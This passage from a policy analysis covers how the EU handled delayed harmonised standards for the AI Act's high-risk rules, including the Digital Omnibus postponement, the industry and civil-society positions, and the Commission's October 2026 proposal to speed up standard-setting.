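Other projects cover parts of the subject, but none has the general scope that JTC 21 approved for accuracy and robustness in 2025. The computer vision and natural language processing standards explain how to evaluate those systems' accuracy, but they would not help a bank that scores loan applicants from income and repayment records. ISO/IEC 4213, an international standard under revision or development, is closer to what the bank needs because it covers measuring the performance of AI that classifies or predicts. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness, but only for neural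 networks.

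## How did the Commission, legislators and industry respond?

The Commission defended the AI Act's timetable in the summer of 2025, then proposed in November that the high-risk rules apply only once standards or other support were available. Legislators agreed to postpone the rules but dropped that condition. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

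### From reassurance to postponement

When CEN and CENELEC said in April 2025 that their work would extend into 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that standards "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them, though he acknowledged that standards would make compliance "much easier". The Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies if necessary, according to Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, but Regnier did not say what these might be.

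The EU's digital ministers discussed a delay when they met in Luxembourg in June. Poland suggested a pause, and Czechia wanted one of at least two years. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the meeting that "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were late (full remark in CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays*, 2025). Late standards were one reason the subject came up, and *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also mentions mounting pressure from the US government.

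A month later the Commission sounded firmer. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause. Regnier answered the next day that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. He was referring to the Act's existing deadlines, which the Commission cannot suspend on its own. But another spokesperson said "all options remain open" for the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments the Commission was already preparing, so the Commission had not ruled out changing the law.

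The Commission proposed that change on 19 November 2025. In January 2026 Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a European Parliament committee that "these standards are not ready" and that the proposal would give the Commission more time to work on guidelines, specifications or standards. In *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, Andrews calls this a reversal in tone. By January, CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026, after the first high-risk rules were due to apply in August. Keeping the August date would have meant applying the rules without the standards, an approach Regnier had described in April as workable.

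### Industry's case for more time

The signatories of the July letter included the heads of ASML, Philips, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). They wanted the two-year "clock-stop" to cover the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose AI models, which were due to apply that August. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) counts 50 business leaders. By May 2026, more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

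Missing standards were only part of the signatories' case. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that they also wanted time for "further simplification of the new rules" and complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulation. They would probably have asked for changes even if JTC 21 had delivered on time. The rules for general-purpose models do not depend on JTC 21's standards, and for those rules companies were waiting for a separate code of practice, which was also late.

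In a March 2025 study for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, Kilian and colleagues recommended fewer standards and an extension of at least 12 months. They interviewed 23 European AI providers, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They expected most standards at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, which would have left companies roughly six to eight months before August 2026. Putting a single standard into practice realistically takes 6 to 12 months, and CEN and CENELEC were considering about 35. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, summarises the findings.

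The interviewed companies had an interest in a longer deadline. The figure of 35 also overstates what any one of them would have to do, since some of JTC 21's projects fall outside the Commission's request and others apply only to particular technologies. Still, the main argument became stronger as the standards fell further behind schedule. The first standard, EN 18286, came out barely a week before the original August 2026 date.

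The study also estimated that compliance would cost small and medium-sized companies about €200,000 a year or more. This estimate supports its calls for fewer standards and for subsidies better than its call for an extension, because a later deadline would delay the annual cost without reducing it.

### How the proposed link would have worked

Under the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the start of the high-risk rules would have depended on a formal Commission decision that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would have applied six months after that decision to Annex III uses and 12 months after it to AI in regulated products. They would have applied by 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and by 2 August 2028 to products at the latest, so a decision would have brought those dates forward only if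 the Commission made it before 2 June 2027 for Annex III uses or before 2 August 2027 for products.

Under the proposal, support could include harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines, but the text did not specify which of these, or how many, would be "adequate". The Commission could therefore have started the countdown with guidelines alone or waited for every standard in M/613, and companies would have had trouble planning for either. Once the Commission decided, providers of Annex III systems would have had six months, the shortest time the Kilian study considered realistic for a single standard.

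Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser, also pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that companies wanting the rules to apply as late as possible now had a reason to delay the standards further. This created a conflict of interest, because companies employ many of the people who write the standards. If the Commission had made its decision at the end of 2026, the target date for the main standards, the rules would have applied to Annex III uses from the end of June 2027. Delaying the standards could have gained companies only about five more months for those uses and about seven for products.

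Caroli also criticised the Commission for putting the postponement in the same proposal as more controversial changes, such as wider permission to process sensitive personal data. She estimated that a separate amendment could have passed in as little as a couple of months. If negotiations on the full package ran past 2 August 2026, the original rules would apply for a few months and then be suspended.

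### Fixed dates instead

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the deadline.

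The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) drops the link to standards and keeps only the Commission's two latest dates.

| High-risk systems | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
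| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Recital 40 still attributes the new dates to "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and to the late establishment of national authorities. Under the recital, the Commission should have support for companies in place "in due time", but recitals are not binding. If the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless legislators change the law a second time.

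Fixed dates let companies plan, and they remove the incentive to stall that worried Caroli. But companies now bear the risk of further delays to the standards, because the deadlines will not move to match. That risk is greatest for some manufacturers of regulated products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, Article 43 allows this only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the requirements in the AI Act's section on the systems themselves, from risk management to cybersecurity. EN 18286 does not help meet this condition because it covers quality management, which belongs to a different section. If a standard is missing, these manufacturers may have to pay for an outside assessment.

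The regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. According to recital 21, these should build on harmonised standards already cited under both, so much of this work will have to wait for JTC 21's current drafts. Machinery is a partial exception because legislators moved most of its AI requirements into machinery law, but manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards there until machinery has its own.

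### Why the Commission did not write the rules itself

The Act already allows common specifications to substitute for late standards. In October 2025 Commission officials told EU lawmakers that they were not considering these specifications because they lacked the time and resources, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (2025). There is no sign that the Commission had published a draft by early December 2026. Recital 40 describes common specifications as delayed, although the Commission had apparently not begun work on them.

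Lack of resources is a plausible explanation. The Commission would have had to answer the same questions as JTC 21, such as when a remaining risk is acceptable, and then put its text through a procedure involving the member states. It had also taken on the HAS assessments of JTC 21's drafts, which probably require many of the same specialists as writing the text would have.

The Commission planned to issue non-binding guidelines as a stopgap, according to documents CADE cites from Euractiv. Guidelines are quicker to adopt, but they give no presumption of conformity.

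The first important guidelines, on how to determine whether a system is high-risk, were also late. The Commission was supposed to issue them by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not arrive until May. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that companies deserved "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves. Those guidelines deal with which systems the rules cover. The Commission's November proposal lists separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, and only these could partly substitute for a standard.

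### The case against postponement

Civil society groups objected that people would go without protection for longer. *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch's summary of a joint analysis with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, notes that organisations already use AI in workplaces, policing, migration and other sensitive areas. It also blames the Commission for reopening the law instead of supporting "timely work" on standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had already argued in July 2025 that a delay would put fundamental rights at risk for the benefit of large technology companies.

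The delay will permanently exempt some systems from the high-risk rules. Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this to new units of the same type and model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, the cutoff for this exemption would have been August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

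Members of Parliament were less united. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, said in 2025 that a delay was acceptable but a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work". On the day of the Commission's proposal, other members told Euronews that they regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025).

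Caroli argued that the standards were given too much weight. Companies can show compliance in other ways, she said, but the law cannot work without national authorities to enforce it, and many member states had not set theirs up. This is a good argument against treating late standards as the sole reason for postponement. It is less convincing when applied to manufacturers that need standards to avoid an outside assessment, or to small companies that cannot easily devise and defend their own tests.

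The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no meaningful policy options to compare. That reasoning is hard to accept for the postponement, because the Commission could have compared its conditional dates with fixed ones, which legislators eventually chose, or with the option of writing common specifications.

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the AI Act too demanding, but argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mostly postponed its deadlines and left its defects in place. A provider may still lack the standard it needs when the new date arrives. She also doubts that one standard can serve sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, and notes that few assessment bodies are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once.

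Her first point is too pessimistic about quality management. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, giving providers of Annex III systems more than 13 months to apply it. Under the original date they would have had none. But they will have only about eight months to apply the risk management standard if CEN and CENELEC adopt it around the turn of the year and the Commission cites it as quickly as it cited EN 18286. Raposo's doubts about general standards are harder to answer, because extra time does not make a standard more specific. The new request for joint standards may help makers of medical devices and other regulated products, but not schools, employers or police forces.

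### The October 2026 proposal to reform standard-setting

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's general rules on standards so that standards can be developed faster. The Brussels Times describes the main measures without mentioning AI, but several of them correspond to problems that JTC 21 had.

The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, which could prevent the kind of confusion over dates that surrounded M/613. Clearer deadlines would not prevent a repeat of M/593, whose deadline was clear but unrealistic. To avoid that, the Commission would have to base its deadlines on how long drafting takes.

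Wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system would address the problem that JTC 21 had to write so much from scratch. The benefit for AI might be small, because other outside documents could fit the Act as poorly as ISO/IEC 42001 did. A related measure would let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. That could have helped with datasets, where JTC 21 was short of contributors, as long as the other organisations did not rely on the same few experts.

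Companies could also use interim outputs to support a claim of conformity. This would reduce the harm from delays, though it would not speed up drafting. If the agreed draft of EN 18286 had carried some legal recognition, companies could have started work on it with less risk a year before its citation. They would still have faced changes after the Public Enquiry, so the value of this measure depends on how much protection an interim text gives.

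The proposal to clarify the conditions for common specifications addresses the lack of a fallback when standards are late. Clearer conditions might make the Commission quicker to use common specifications, but its officials gave a different reason in 2025 for not using them. Without more staff or outside help, the Commission could have the same difficulty again.

The Commission's proposal includes stronger obligations to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. This responds to complaints about who writes the standards, but it might slow the work down, because JTC 21 was already struggling to reach agreement among a large number of experts.

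Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and even the Digital Omnibus on AI, which legislators treated as urgent, took eight months to pass. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so JTC 21 will probably have to finish most of the current standards under the existing rules.
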